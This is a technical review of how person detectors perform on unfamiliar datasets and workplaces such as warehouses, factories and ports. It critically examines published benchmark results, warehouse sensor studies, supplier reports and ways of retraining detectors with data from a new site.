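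Bhowmick and colleagues made the synthetic images in a simulator. They used an image generator to give one 3D pedestrian model many different faces, then placed the resulting figures in simulated streets. Adding 6,000 of these images to 6,000 real ones raised the same-dataset score from 88.0 to 91.7 on KITTI and from 67.3 to 70.0 on BDD100K.

Synthetic images were a poor replacement for real ones, however. When the training set was kept at 6,000 images, making half of them synthetic raised the KITTI-trained detector's score on BDD100K from 11.1 to only 18.4 and nearly halved its score on KITTI. The experiments also don't compare training on many faces with training on one, so the benefit might come from the simulated streets or from having more images. Varied faces may matter little, because a face is only a few pixels wide on most pedestrians in a driving scene.

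### A large infrared dataset that transfers badly

Thermal infrared cameras record heat rather than visible light, so they can detect people in the dark. *LYNRED Mobility Dataset* (Arbez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) compared five thermal image datasets by training a small detector, YOLOv8n, on each and testing it on all five. Unlike the YOLOv7 detectors, YOLOv8n started from weights learned on COCO.

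LLVIP, the largest of the five, has about 15,000 training images from fixed surveillance cameras. LYNRED has 3,168, filmed from a car around Grenoble in all seasons, in places ranging from city streets to ski resorts. The researchers kept only one frame every three seconds so that the images would be more varied. These are the AP scores for people, again at an IoU of 0.5:

| Tested on | Trained on LLVIP | Trained on LYNRED | Trained on the test dataset |
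|---|---|---|---|
| LLVIP | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| LYNRED | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| FLIR ADAS | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| FLIR Aligned | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| M3FD | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The LLVIP detector has the best same-dataset score but by far the worst scores elsewhere, averaging 0.20 on the other four datasets. The LYNRED detector averages 0.69 outside its own dataset with about a fifth as many training images, so a large number of images doesn't guarantee much variety.

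The datasets differ in viewpoint as well as variety. FLIR and LYNRED images come from vehicles, as do some of M3FD's, so the LLVIP detector is tested on images from a new viewpoint. Arbez and colleagues point out that people in LLVIP are at a controlled distance from the camera, which makes their boxes larger and more uniform. But the LYNRED detector still scores 0.77 on LLVIP, despite the opposite change in viewpoint.

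Fixed cameras are common in factories and warehouses, so a supplier might quote a score like LLVIP's 0.96. That score is very weak evidence of how well the detector would work with a different set of cameras.

Combining datasets doesn't always help. A detector trained on LLVIP, FLIR Aligned, M3FD and LYNRED together scores 0.61 on FLIR ADAS, compared with 0.62 for one trained on LYNRED alone, even though FLIR Aligned is a subset of FLIR ADAS.

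### Large pre-trained models

Pre-trained models such as CLIP have learned from far more images than any pedestrian dataset contains, which makes them an obvious thing to try. Park, Kim and Ro (2024), in *Robust Pedestrian Detection via Constructing Versatile Pedestrian Knowledge Bank*, used CLIP to help a detector recognize people:

1. They cut people out of CrowdHuman images and ran the crops through CLIP, which turned each one into a list of features.
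2. They grouped these features into 50 typical patterns and adjusted the patterns to separate people from backgrounds.
3. They connected the patterns to an ordinary detector, which could then use them when deciding whether a region contained a person.

The method lowered the miss rate of one detector, Sparse R-CNN, from 10.0% to 7.6% on CityPersons and from 3.1% to 2.7% on Caltech. Park and colleagues present this as evidence that the method works in diverse scenes. But they trained the detector separately on each dataset before testing it there, so both figures are same-dataset results.

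The term "cross-dataset" can also be misleading. *When Pedestrian Detection Meets Multi-Modal Learning* (2024) introduces MMPedestron, a model that works with several kinds of sensor, and includes a "cross-dataset transfer evaluation" in which the model first trains on images from the new dataset. This measures how well the model adapts to a new dataset, but not how well it works without training on it.

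### Detectors that take a text prompt

Another group of models can detect new kinds of objects without retraining. With Grounding DINO, a well-known example, the user types a word such as "person" and the model draws boxes around whatever matches it. Researchers call a test of such a model "zero-shot" if the model hasn't trained on the test dataset.

A model tested zero-shot on pedestrians may still have been trained on labelled people. *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2023) lists Grounding DINO's training data, which includes Objects365 and two large collections of images with text, and notes that people and cars are not rare in the real world. For pedestrians, a zero-shot test is effectively a cross-dataset test with an unusually large training set.

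*VL-DINO* (2026) reports a strong AP of 50.0 on COCO, a dataset of ordinary photographs, without training on it. GLIP-T, an older text-prompted detector with a smaller backbone, scores 46.7. AP on COCO is averaged over many kinds of object, so it doesn't show how well a detector finds people, let alone people in street scenes.

The closest result for pedestrians comes from *Beyond Boundaries* (2025), which tested Grounding DINO on Foggy Cityscapes, a version of the Cityscapes street images with artificial fog. It compared Grounding DINO with a detector that had a smaller backbone and was trained on the clear images.

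| Object | Grounding DINO, no Cityscapes training (AP) | Detector trained on clear Cityscapes (AP) |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 33.4 | 38.9 |
| Rider | 16.7 | 39.3 |
| Car | 49.7 | 46.5 |
| Truck | 32.8 | 15.1 |
| Bus | 46.5 | 34.2 |
| Mean of eight classes | 34.3 | 29.6 |

Grounding DINO scores higher than the other detector on average but lower on people. Part of the reason may be that Cityscapes labels cyclists as riders, so a "person" box around a cyclist counts as a false positive, and only the other detector had learned that rule from the training labels.

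The detector trained on a few thousand labelled images from the right streets found people better than the one trained on a huge general collection, even though fog was new to both. The gap of 5.5 points is fairly small, however, and a company with no labelled images of its own can't train the first kind of detector.

Published miss rates for text-prompted detectors on CityPersons, Caltech or EuroCity Persons are hard to find. Without them, these models can't be compared directly with Cascade R-CNN, which reached miss rates of 9.7% and 2.5% with staged training in 2021.

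### Where the benchmark results stand

The leaderboards for the three main street datasets have largely stopped changing. Eurocity Persons' *Detection benchmark* no longer accepts entries, and its final daytime ranking has SPNet first, with 4.2% from 2020, and LSFM second. For CityPersons, the lowest miss rate on the community leaderboard OpenCodePapers' *pedestrian detection on citypersons* is 6.23%, from 2022, followed by LSFM's 6.38%. It lists nothing newer than April 2023. For Caltech, LSFM ranks first in OpenCodePapers' *pedestrian detection on caltech*, with 0.87%.

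The Caltech score is slightly better than the 0.88% human baseline, so Khan and colleagues announced that LSFM was the first detector to beat it. But that version had trained on Caltech as well as other datasets. Without any Caltech training images, LSFM's lowest miss rate on Caltech was 11.7%. That is about four times the 3.1% it scores after training on Caltech alone, which is a more even comparison because neither rate comes from the version trained on Caltech plus extra data.

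LSFM isn't the best detector for every unfamiliar dataset, so the next table compares the lowest miss rates that any detector in these studies reached with and without training on the test dataset. The CityPersons and EuroCity Persons figures are for the public validation images, so they differ slightly from those on the leaderboards.

| Tested on | Lowest with training on that dataset | Lowest without |
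|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | 6.7% (LSFM) | 9.4% (LSFM, trained on EuroCity Persons) |
| Caltech | 0.87% (LSFM) | 2.5% (Cascade R-CNN, trained on Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons) |
| EuroCity Persons | 4.1% (LSFM) | 11.6% (F2DNet, trained on CityPersons) |

The drop is much smaller than the roughly 30 points that detectors lost on CityPersons when they trained only on Caltech, but detectors still do better when they train on images from the target dataset. Without those images, the lowest miss rate is 1.4 times as high on CityPersons and nearly three times as high on the other two datasets.

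The EuroCity Persons figure is the least certain. If F2DNet's oddly good 11.6% is wrong, the true gap is larger. On the other hand, F2DNet was trained on only 2,975 images, and none of these studies tested training on web images and then on CityPersons, which might have narrowed the gap.

Detectors still have trouble with some street scenes, despite a near-human score on Caltech. LSFM has a miss rate of 18.7% on TJU-Pedestrian-Traffic, a newer dataset with both day and night images, even after training on it.

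### Whether the training data includes the test images

Very large training collections may already include the test images, which creates a new problem for cross-dataset tests. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the web, and outsiders can't search that collection for copies of test images.

CityPersons is particularly exposed to overlap with training data because Zhang and colleagues made it by adding boxes to existing Cityscapes images, including those for validation and testing. Any model trained on all of Cityscapes has therefore been trained on the CityPersons test images, even if it never used a CityPersons label. *VLPD* (2023) describes a mild form of this overlap, in which Cityscapes labels improved an earlier detector's results on CityPersons because the two datasets share images. The Foggy Cityscapes test has the same weakness because its images are Cityscapes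 images with fog added.

Overlap between the training data and the test set inflates the score most when the training images come with boxes around the people, because those boxes are the answers the detector is tested on. Images with only captions inflate it much less, although the model may still learn features of the buildings and the camera. Driving datasets are mostly distributed as downloadable archives, not as captioned pictures on web pages, so a general web crawl would probably pick up only scattered examples, such as figures from papers.

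Overlap between training and test images probably doesn't explain Cascade R-CNN's 3.4% on Caltech, because CrowdHuman's images came from web searches, which would be unlikely to return frames from Caltech's videos. For models with web-scale training data, it would be safer to test on unpublished images or on images recorded after the training data was collected. A company's own camera footage is usually unpublished.

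## Measurements in warehouses and other workplaces

Detecting people in warehouses and factories differs from detecting them on streets because workers crouch, kneel and sit, wear reflective clothing, carry goods and stand close to shelves and machines. A few research groups have tested detectors in such places after training them elsewhere. Most of their studies are small, and several use sensors other than an ordinary camera.

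Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to whatever reflects them, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points without colour. An RGB-D camera records both colour and distance. Detectors for these sensors estimate where a person is in the room as well as in the image, so some researchers score them by position error in metres instead of by IoU.

### Three minutes in a food-factory warehouse

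The most detailed comparison comes from Bosch's research department. Linder, Vaskevicius and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics*, recorded more than 55 hours of data with mobile robots in warehouse settings. They labelled only three minutes of it, all from the warehouse of a food factory, in two scenes:

- In the busy scene, the robot stood still in an open area. People pushed carts and pallet trucks, often hid one another, and sometimes sat or knelt.
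- In the storeroom, the robot drove through a narrow space with one or two people, who were always upright but often close to shelves, walls or the robot itself.

The robot carried an RGB-D camera, a 3D lidar and a safety laser that scans a single plane near the floor. A detection counted as correct if it was within half a metre of the person's true position on the floor. The scoring covered only the area in the camera's view and excluded people with fewer than seven lidar points on them. The AP figures therefore aren't comparable with those for street images.

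None of these detectors had trained on real data from the warehouse:

| Detector | Sensor | Training data | AP, busy scene | AP, storeroom | AP, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 with depth lookup | RGB-D camera | COCO | 68.7 | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| RGB-D YOLO | RGB-D camera | COCO and synthetic images | 91.1 | 99.0 | 93.5 |
| PartA2-Net | 3D lidar | KITTI | 87.8 | 67.0 | 83.5 |
| PointPillars | 3D lidar | KITTI | 77.5 | 72.8 | 76.3 |
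| SECOND | 3D lidar | KITTI | 82.3 | 87.5 | 84.1 |
| SECOND-DV | 3D lidar | KITTI | 82.9 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| DR-SPAAM | Floor-level laser | Elderly-care facility | 74.4 | 91.2 | 79.8 |

YOLOv3 is the closest to an ordinary camera system. It finds people in the colour image, and a simple program then reads the distance from the pixels inside the box around each person. Its AP was 68.7 in the busy scene, and much of the problem is probably the distance reading rather than a failure to recognize warehouse workers. If a cart covers most of the box, the program may read the cart's distance and put the person in the wrong place, which counts as both a miss and a false positive.

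RGB-D YOLO, which was trained on synthetic images to predict a person's position directly, scored 22 points higher in the same scene. The score of 68.7 is therefore weak evidence that a detector trained on COCO photographs misses people at work. It is better evidence that a system can detect a person but misjudge their distance, which would matter a great deal if the system controlled a forklift's brakes.

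Linder and colleagues developed RGB-D YOLO themselves and had already tested an earlier version on part of the same data, which gives it an advantage that the table doesn't show. Their design choices may therefore suit this warehouse, even though the detector never trained on real images from it.

### The best detector changes from room to room

The four lidar detectors trained on KITTI rank very differently in the two scenes. PartA2-Net is the best in the busy scene and the worst in the storeroom, where its AP is 20.8 points lower. SECOND and SECOND-DV both do better in the storeroom, so it can't simply be harder for lidar.

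PartA2-Net still found most of the people in the storeroom, but it raised many more false alarms. Linder and colleagues suggest that it failed to generalize from open outdoor scenes to cluttered rooms. Its peak F1 score fell from 0.89 in the busy scene to 0.64 in the storeroom. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and peak F1 is the highest value that any single threshold gives.

An older lidar method called Object3D did far worse, with its AP falling from 77.1 to 12.6. It groups nearby points and then classifies each group. When someone stands against a wall, the person's points can be grouped with the wall's, so the classifier never receives a group shaped like a person.

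PointPillars had beaten SECOND on KITTI and on nuScenes, another driving benchmark, but in the warehouse it scored 4.8 points lower than SECOND in the busy scene and 14.7 points lower in the storeroom. A company might well choose PointPillars for a small robot because it needs about a quarter as much graphics memory, and the driving benchmarks would not have revealed its weaker performance in the warehouse.

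DR-SPAAM uses a floor-level laser that scans only a thin slice of the room at leg height, yet it scored 91.2 in the storeroom, slightly above the best KITTI-trained lidar detector. It was trained on indoor data, which may have helped. Linder and colleagues attribute the score more simply to everyone in the storeroom being upright and no other forklifts blocking the laser. In the busy scene, where carts and forks did block it, DR-SPAAM scored 74.4.

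They conclude, more favourably than these examples suggest, that the leading detectors from other fields, such as driving and elderly care, are generally also the best ones in the warehouse. Their results support this well at a coarse level. DR-SPAAM has a combined AP of 79.8, compared with 50.7 for the oldest laser method they tested, and SECOND-DV improves on SECOND here as it does on driving data. Dollár and colleagues had found the same coarse agreement across street datasets.

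Buyers, though, usually choose between detectors near the top. Three minutes of labelled data isn't enough to measure small differences between these detectors reliably, because successive frames show the same few people in the same surroundings. The 0.8-point difference between DR-SPAAM and SECOND-DV in the storeroom could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a fall of 20 or 60 points, but even those results come from one short visit to each room.

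### What site data added

Linder and colleagues also trained a version of SECOND-DV on data recorded in the same warehouse as the test scenes, but at different times. They used RGB-D YOLO to label about 27,000 frames and trained the lidar detector from scratch on those labels, so nobody had to mark people in the point clouds by hand.

| SECOND-DV | Busy scene | Storeroom | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
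| AP, trained on KITTI | 82.9 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| AP, trained on the warehouse | 94.4 | 97.9 | 93.9 |
| Peak F1, trained on KITTI | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Peak F1, trained on the warehouse | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Retraining on site data raised AP by 7.9 points over the two scenes combined, based on the paper's table (its text gives 6.9). It did not raise peak F1. The retrained detector can find more people if the threshold is low enough, which raises AP, but at the single best threshold for both scenes it does about as well as the KITTI version.

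The combined score in the last row, 0.87, is lower than the score for either scene alone. If it pools the detections from both scenes, as it appears to, this can only happen when the best threshold differs between them. Someone who chose the best threshold for the busy scene and kept it in the storeroom would get an F1 of about 0.87 or less there, instead of 0.94. Both scenes come from one building, and the detector had trained on data from that building.

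### Work clothes

A detector may also depend on what people wear. In *Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber*, Yan, Schreiberhuber and colleagues (2020) describe FLOBOT, a cleaning robot with a lidar on top. They trained a classifier on 968 point clusters of people and 968 of other things, all from a university atrium. They tested it on people in an airport, a supermarket and a warehouse, with 415 labelled examples from each place.

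They describe the classifier's ability to generalize as "extremely limited", which they attribute to differences in backgrounds and clothing. The classifier relied heavily on how strongly a surface reflects the laser, and warehouse work clothes reflect it very differently from what people wear at a university. The clothing explanation is plausible, but the effect of clothing is hard to separate from that of the backgrounds. A version trained without the reflection measurements would have shown how much of the loss came from clothing.

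Yan and colleagues got much better results from a simple rule with no learned assumptions about clothing. It accepts any cluster of points 0.2 to 1 metre wide, 0.2 to 1 metre deep and 0.5 to 2 metres tall.

| Place | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Airport | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Supermarket | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Warehouse | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.92 |

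The rule transfers well because people are about the same size everywhere. Recall in the three new places stays within four points of recall at the university, and the warehouse has the best results. Yan and colleagues attribute the warehouse results to its simple surroundings and small number of people. The warehouse recording included only five people and lasted less than four minutes.

With a recall of 0.92, the rule found about 382 of the 415 labelled people in the warehouse, but its precision was 0.48, so it must also have accepted about 414 things that weren't people. Yan and colleagues chose to tolerate these false alarms because a cleaning robot that stops too often is better than one that hits someone.

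The accuracy of 0.94, which is the share of all clusters that the rule judged correctly, is nearly meaningless because most clusters in a warehouse are shelves, boxes and other objects. The rule made roughly 447 mistakes, including the 33 people it missed. A program that rejected every cluster would find nobody but make only 415 mistakes, so its accuracy would be slightly higher.

The size limits would also normally reject a person lying flat on the floor, who is too low (less than half a metre tall) and too long (more than a metre).

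Clothing seems to be less of a problem for detectors trained on large collections of colour photographs. Linder and colleagues report that a detector pre-trained on COCO had no trouble with unusual protective clothing. People in COCO wear varied clothing, whereas the FLOBOT classifier was trained on fewer than a thousand examples from a single building. But the evidence from the food factory covers only the clothing worn there.

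Part of the problem with laser sensors is physical, because clothing can change the signal. Tihay, Lamy and colleagues at INRS, the French institute for occupational safety, give the example of a laser scanner that may fail to detect a person dressed in black in *Prévention des collisions engins — piétons*. High-visibility clothing can have the opposite effect on the signal.

### People who aren't standing up

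The best evidence on posture comes from *Multi-band Hough Forests for Detecting Humans with Reflective Safety Clothing*, an older study at Örebro University. Mosberger, Leibe and colleagues mounted cameras on a forklift at a working production site and labelled 3,500 people in 6,000 frames. In 39.4% of the cases, the box around the person was wider than 0.6 times its height, which they took to mean that the person wasn't upright.

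They ran two unmodified pedestrian detectors on these images, a HOG detector and a deformable part model, both trained on INRIA. Neither performed satisfactorily. INRIA had done well as a training set in the 2014 transfer table, but its variety wasn't enough to make these detectors work in a factory. Both detectors are far weaker than current neural networks, so the result is only weak evidence of how a modern detector would do on the same frames.

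Mosberger and colleagues then built a detector for this kind of site. It combined a colour camera with two near-infrared cameras whose flashes make reflective strips shine. For training, they photographed people in safety vests in a studio, standing, sitting, kneeling, crouching and lying down. They added 100 background images from industrial sites, including the one where they ran the test.

They compared it with an earlier method of their own, which used only the reflective strips and always drew an upright box. These are the scores at the threshold where precision and recall are equal:

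| People | Earlier method | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 86% | 83% |
| All postures | 58% | 74% |

The earlier method would have ranked first in a test with only upright people. Most pedestrian benchmarks are similar to such a test, because people on streets are nearly always standing or walking.

Part of the drop in accuracy for people who aren't upright comes from the scoring. When Mosberger and colleagues lowered the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.3, results for these people improved greatly. In many of the apparent misses, the detector had found the person but drawn a box of the wrong shape. A collision warning could still work with such a box, so a benchmark score may understate a detector's usefulness for that purpose.

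The test behind the 74% figure also favoured the new detector, because some of the detector's background images came from the test site and every worker wore the same type of vest as the people in the studio. The method starts by looking for reflective strips, so it can't detect a visitor without a vest, or a worker whose strips are all hidden behind a load.

### Three nearly equal models at an Amazon warehouse

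The largest gap between laboratory and workplace results comes from a study of warehouse equipment rather than people. In *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, Amazon's Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to find faulty forks on the lifts that move goods between floors. They trained three detectors on 5,866 laboratory images to find two kinds of part on each fork. A fixed rule then reported a fault if the parts' spacing or alignment was wrong.

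They tested the detectors on 1,467 other laboratory images, then ran them without retraining on 1,089 images from one lift at a working warehouse.

| Model | Laboratory mean AP | Warehouse accuracy | Warehouse false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 63.4% | 36.6% |
| RTMDet | 95.3% | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 93.4% | 6.6% |

In the laboratory, the three models scored within 1.2 points of one another, and Liu and colleagues expected them to find faults about equally well. In the warehouse, RTMDet judged about 35 of the 1,089 images correctly, and Grounding DINO about 1,017.

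In every row, accuracy and the false-positive rate (the share of sound forks reported as faulty) add up to 100%. This would almost certainly not happen for all three models if the images had included real faults, so apparently every fork in the test was sound. A program that always reported "no fault" would have scored 100% on such a test, and the results don't show how many faults the models would miss.

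Another difference is that the laboratory score measures how well a model finds individual parts, whereas the warehouse score measures whether the final verdict is right. One badly placed box can make the verdict wrong. If a fork had ten parts and a model placed each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right in only about 60% of images. So some of the fall could have appeared in the laboratory if Liu and colleagues had scored verdicts there. The difference in scoring doesn't explain why the models ended up so far apart.

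Liu and colleagues think the difference comes from the backbone, which is a Swin transformer in Grounding DINO and a convolutional network in the other two models. They cite research in which transformers performed better on unfamiliar images, but with only three models compared, their explanation is a guess. Grounding DINO's usual pre-training also covers far more images and kinds of object, which could explain the difference just as well. Swin also had no general advantage on unfamiliar images in the 2022 pedestrian tests by Hasan and colleagues.

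The lift had only 20 forks, so each one appears in about 54 of the images. Liu and colleagues therefore propose reporting a fault only after two or more alarms for the same fork, which they expect to reduce the false-positive rate to zero. But Grounding DINO raised about 72 false alarms, an average of between three and four per fork. Unless the two alarms had to come close together, most forks without faults would still be reported as faulty. Even with that requirement, whatever caused the first false alarm, such as an odd reflection on one fork, could cause the next.

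### Where the camera can go

Liu and colleagues tried to make the warehouse images resemble the laboratory ones. In the laboratory, they compared several camera positions and chose a tripod on the floor directly in front of the lift. From there the camera captured one fork at a time against a plain wall. They also wrote a trigger that took a picture only when a fork passed through a chosen part of the view.

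The team had to change its plan for a floor camera at the first warehouse, because one of the two lifts stopped about a metre above the floor and maintenance staff might need to remove equipment directly above the camera. They moved the camera near the existing security cameras. Each picture then showed two forks, so they had to write extra code to separate them.

At a second warehouse, wires blocked the floor position. A fisheye camera mounted on the wires didn't show some of the parts, and a view from the top of the lift wasn't frontal enough. Liu and colleagues estimated that they would need more than 100,000 training images to cover the changing backgrounds there. The table has no results from this site, so the 93.4% comes from the warehouse where they could roughly reproduce the laboratory view. A figure averaged over both sites might have been much lower.

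Person detectors face the same limits, because walls, cranes and machines restrict where a camera can go. In *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*, Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026) mounted a lidar on a crane almost three metres above the floor. They considered the view so different from driving data that they fine-tuned every detector on site data before testing it.

### Reports from suppliers and safety institutes

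Forklifts are an obvious place for a person-detecting camera. Germany recorded 18,491 reportable accidents with industrial trucks, including hand-guided ones, in 2023. Seven were fatal, and in nearly half of all cases a truck or its load crushed, struck or ran over the victim. These figures appear in *Personen-/Objektdetektion, Warnung in Gefahrenbereichen* (2026), a buyers' guide from the German industry network Netzwerk Baumaschinen NRMM CV.

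Many such cameras are already on sale, but it is hard to find public measurements of one unchanged camera's detection rate at several workplaces, which a buyer would ideally want. Suppliers' knowledge is the next best source. For *Prevention of Collisions Between Mobile Machinery and Pedestrian Workers*, a study for IRSST, Quebec's institute for occupational safety, Gauthier, Burlet-Vienney and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven suppliers. The interviews focused on construction sites and involved no tests.

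According to these suppliers, AI cameras can miss a person lying on the ground and can mistake traffic cones or fire hydrants for people. They may or may not detect people who are crouching or visible only from the waist up. The camera's height and angle are crucial because they determine whether a person looks like those in the training images. Some suppliers believe that systems trained on industrial images work better than those trained on road traffic. Suppliers have an interest in this claim, but it fits the forklift results in Örebro's study.

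Gauthier and colleagues also found that technical specifications often omit detection limits and training data, or describe them inconsistently, which makes it difficult to compare products before buying. Some failures are unrelated to the detector, such as when dirt on the lens reduces performance or when a system takes up to 30 seconds to start after the driver turns on the vehicle.

The most common complaint is too many alarms, which all seven suppliers named as the main reason customers ask for changes after installation. The street benchmarks help explain the number of alarms. At 0.1 false positives per image, near the middle of the range for the log-average miss rate, a camera that processes ten images a second would produce 3,600 false detections an hour. Many would be repeat detections of the same object, such as a cone, in successive images. A product can filter out brief detections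 or ignore distant ones, but a driver would still hear far more alarms than one would expect from the benchmark figure.

Most of the suppliers recommend combining several kinds of sensor, but the food-factory results show that combining them too simply can make detection worse. RGB-D YOLO alone had a peak F1 of 0.94 over the two scenes. When Linder and colleagues added detections from the lidar and the floor-level laser, peak F1 fell to 0.89, because the weaker detectors contributed more false alarms than useful detections. They suggest using lidar only outside the camera's field of view, or weighing the sensors against one another more carefully.

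Safety specialists have set out what tests of these systems should cover. At INRS, Tihay and colleagues ask for precise information on when a system fails to detect someone, its limits of use and the tests needed to confirm its performance. Netzwerk Baumaschinen NRMM CV recommends validation images that evenly cover the whole intended range of use, which can reveal weaknesses such as poor detection of kneeling people. It also says detection should depend on features such as the head, arms and legs rather than clothing colour. The Örebro detector, which detects yellow vests with reflective strips, would not meet that standard.

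According to the German guide, synthetic images are suitable at least for validation and testing because the gap between rendered and real images is now very small. The poor results from replacing real training images with synthetic pedestrians give some reason to doubt this. A gap large enough to cause those results could also make a synthetic test misleading.

The guide calls for the final test to use images that the detector has never processed, and notes that these typically come from the customer or a certification body. A company that wants such a test for its own warehouse may therefore have to record and label the images itself.

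## Trials of retraining with data from the new site

A company that records its own site to test a detector could also use some of the images to retrain it. The usual method is to fine-tune a detector already trained on public data. Methods differ mainly in the data they need from the site. The least laborious need only footage with nobody in it, while the most laborious need someone to draw a box around every person by hand.

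### Footage with nobody in it

Images without people can train a detector to ignore background, and nobody has to draw boxes on them because any detection in them is a false alarm. Nousi, Mpampis and colleagues (2022) tried this in *A Novel Dataset for Evaluating and Alleviating Domain Shift for Human Detection*, using a farm robot with wide-angle cameras at the front and back. They labelled 805 images from fields, of which only 158 showed people. They fine-tuned SSD, a one-stage detector trained on COCO, on different parts of this data, and in some runs they added COCO images of people.

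| Fine-tuned on | Precision | Recall | AP for people in COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.1 | 55.4 | 37.0 |
| Empty fields | 78.9 | 55.5 | – |
| Fields with people | 89.3 | 63.2 | – |
| Both | 90.9 | 63.3 | – |
| Empty fields and COCO | 79.4 | 53.5 | 36.4 |
| Fields with people and COCO | 94.3 | 67.0 | 34.9 |
| Both and COCO | 93.9 | 70.1 | 36.8 |

Training on the empty fields removed many false alarms but barely changed recall, presumably because the fields contain no examples of the people the detector had been missing. A detector that trains only on background can start rejecting people too, so Nousi and colleagues recommend a low learning rate and few training steps.

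Empty footage could therefore be a cheap way to reduce false alarms that annoy forklift drivers. But a system that has to stop a machine before it hits someone depends on recall, and by these figures even the best version missed three people in ten. Images with people improved both measures more, and the detector can also learn the background from them because they show the fields.

The figure of three in ten may be too pessimistic, though. The paper gives precision and recall for an IoU of 0.5, but the recall doesn't fit its AP figures. On the images with people, the original detector has an AP of 49.8, which seems to be an average over IoU requirements up to 0.95. AP can't exceed recall, so a detector that found only 55.4% of people at an IoU of 0.5 would need almost perfect boxes to average 49.8. More likely, the "precision" column is AP at an IoU of 0.5, and the "recall" column is an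 average that includes much stricter requirements. The best version would then find over 90% of people at an IoU of 0.5, with a low enough confidence threshold. On either reading, the empty fields barely changed recall.

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers divided the images between training and testing. All the labelled images come from one recording session, so the test set may show the same fields and people as the training set.

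### Public images that resemble the site

*Dataset Curation for a Domain-specific People Detection System* (Benkert, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studies people detection at container terminals, where workers still unlock containers and manoeuvre trucks near automated cranes. Ports are critical infrastructure, and privacy rules often prohibit recording and labelling new images there.

One study selects public images that resemble those from a port. It compares the features that a network computes from each image, so nobody has to label the port's own pictures. The study then fine-tunes YOLOv8 on the selected images with their existing labels. It reports better performance after little training, but the abstract gives no figures.

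The idea is plausible because staged training on public data also worked best when it ended with the dataset most like the test images. But the method is limited to public data, which may include few people photographed from a crane.

### Unlabelled footage

If a site can record people but not label them, a detector can produce the labels itself. Researchers call these pseudo-labels. Training a detector on its own output would mostly repeat its mistakes, so the better methods bring in other information. Zhang and Hoai (2023), in *Object Detection with Self-Supervised Scene Adaptation*, developed one for fixed cameras:

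1. Two detectors trained on COCO mark people and vehicles in past footage.
2. A tracker follows each one for up to two seconds forwards and backwards, which recovers some that the detectors missed in neighbouring frames.
3. The program merges duplicate boxes.
4. It copies people and vehicles from one frame into another at the same position, which makes new training images that still look natural.
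5. It combines the uncovered parts of many frames into a picture of the empty scene, and gives the detector the difference between that picture and each new frame.

The test covered 100 public webcams in 16 countries, with a separate copy of the detector adapted to each. Each copy was trained on the first 90 minutes of its webcam's video and tested on the rest. AP rose by an average of 3.8 points from 42.0. With the pseudo-labels alone it rose by only 1.7, so most of the gain came from the last two steps, especially the picture of the empty scene.

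Three of the six earlier methods that Zhang and Hoai ran on the same videos lowered AP, one by 3.8 points. Another helped at first but became much worse if training continued past 1,000 steps. Without labelled test images, a company wouldn't know whether retraining had improved its detector or made it worse.

Gains can be far larger when the original system works badly. *MVUDA* (2024) adapts systems that combine several overlapping cameras, and reports that MODA rose from 35.9% to 82.4% in one transfer. MODA is 100% minus misses and false alarms, both counted as percentages of the number of people present.

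In *Self-Supervised Fixed-Scene Adaptation for Object-Detection in Real-Time Surveillance*, a master's thesis with the camera maker Axis, Justad (2026) repeated the webcam experiment with newer detectors and 30 minutes of footage per camera. The table gives the best of several adaptation methods for each detector. Most of these methods trained the detector on labels made by SAM 3, a large model that finds whatever a text prompt describes.

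| Detector | AP before | AP after |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 nano | 24.1 | 37.5 |
| YOLO11 large | 42.3 | 47.2 |
| RF-DETR nano | 41.1 | 47.6 |
| RF-DETR medium | 45.4 | 49.1 |

The weakest detector improved the most with adaptation, but it still performed worse afterward than RF-DETR nano did before adaptation. If the hardware can run a better detector, switching to it may help more than adapting a poor one.

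Justad also tested the effect of a scene change by using an image generator to turn one camera's summer test images into winter ones. Every detector adapted to the summer scene did worse relative to its unadapted version than it had on the original images. The test covered only one scene, with artificial snow, but detectors adapted to a warehouse might have the same problem when its shelves are rearranged.

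### Errors in automatic labels

Another sensor can supply the labels. In *Self-Supervised Person Detection in 2D Range Data using a Calibrated Camera*, Jia, Steinweg and colleagues (2020) used a robot's camera to label training data for detectors that use its leg-height laser. A detector draws a box around a person in the camera image. A program then finds the laser points inside the lower half of the box, splits them into a near and a far group, and takes the near group to be the person.

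These are the AP scores for two laser detectors, where a detection counts if it is within half a metre of the person:

| Training | DROW3 | DR-SPAAM |
|---|---|---|
| Older dataset only | 70.8 | 68.3 |
| Camera labels | 77.3 | 75.5 |
| Camera labels, with training that tolerates errors | 79.0 | 78.3 |
| Camera labels, with the wrong ones removed | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Human labels | 82.9 | 84.9 |

The camera labels were correct for about 92% of the laser points on people and more than 99% of those on background. Even so, removing the errors closed 3.5 points of the 5.6-point gap between DROW3 trained on camera labels and DROW3 trained on human labels.

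Some of the errors would be common in a warehouse. The program treats the nearest thing in the box as the person, which is wrong when someone is standing behind a cart. The camera also sat too high to see the legs of people close to the robot, so the method made no labels within one metre, where a collision is most likely.

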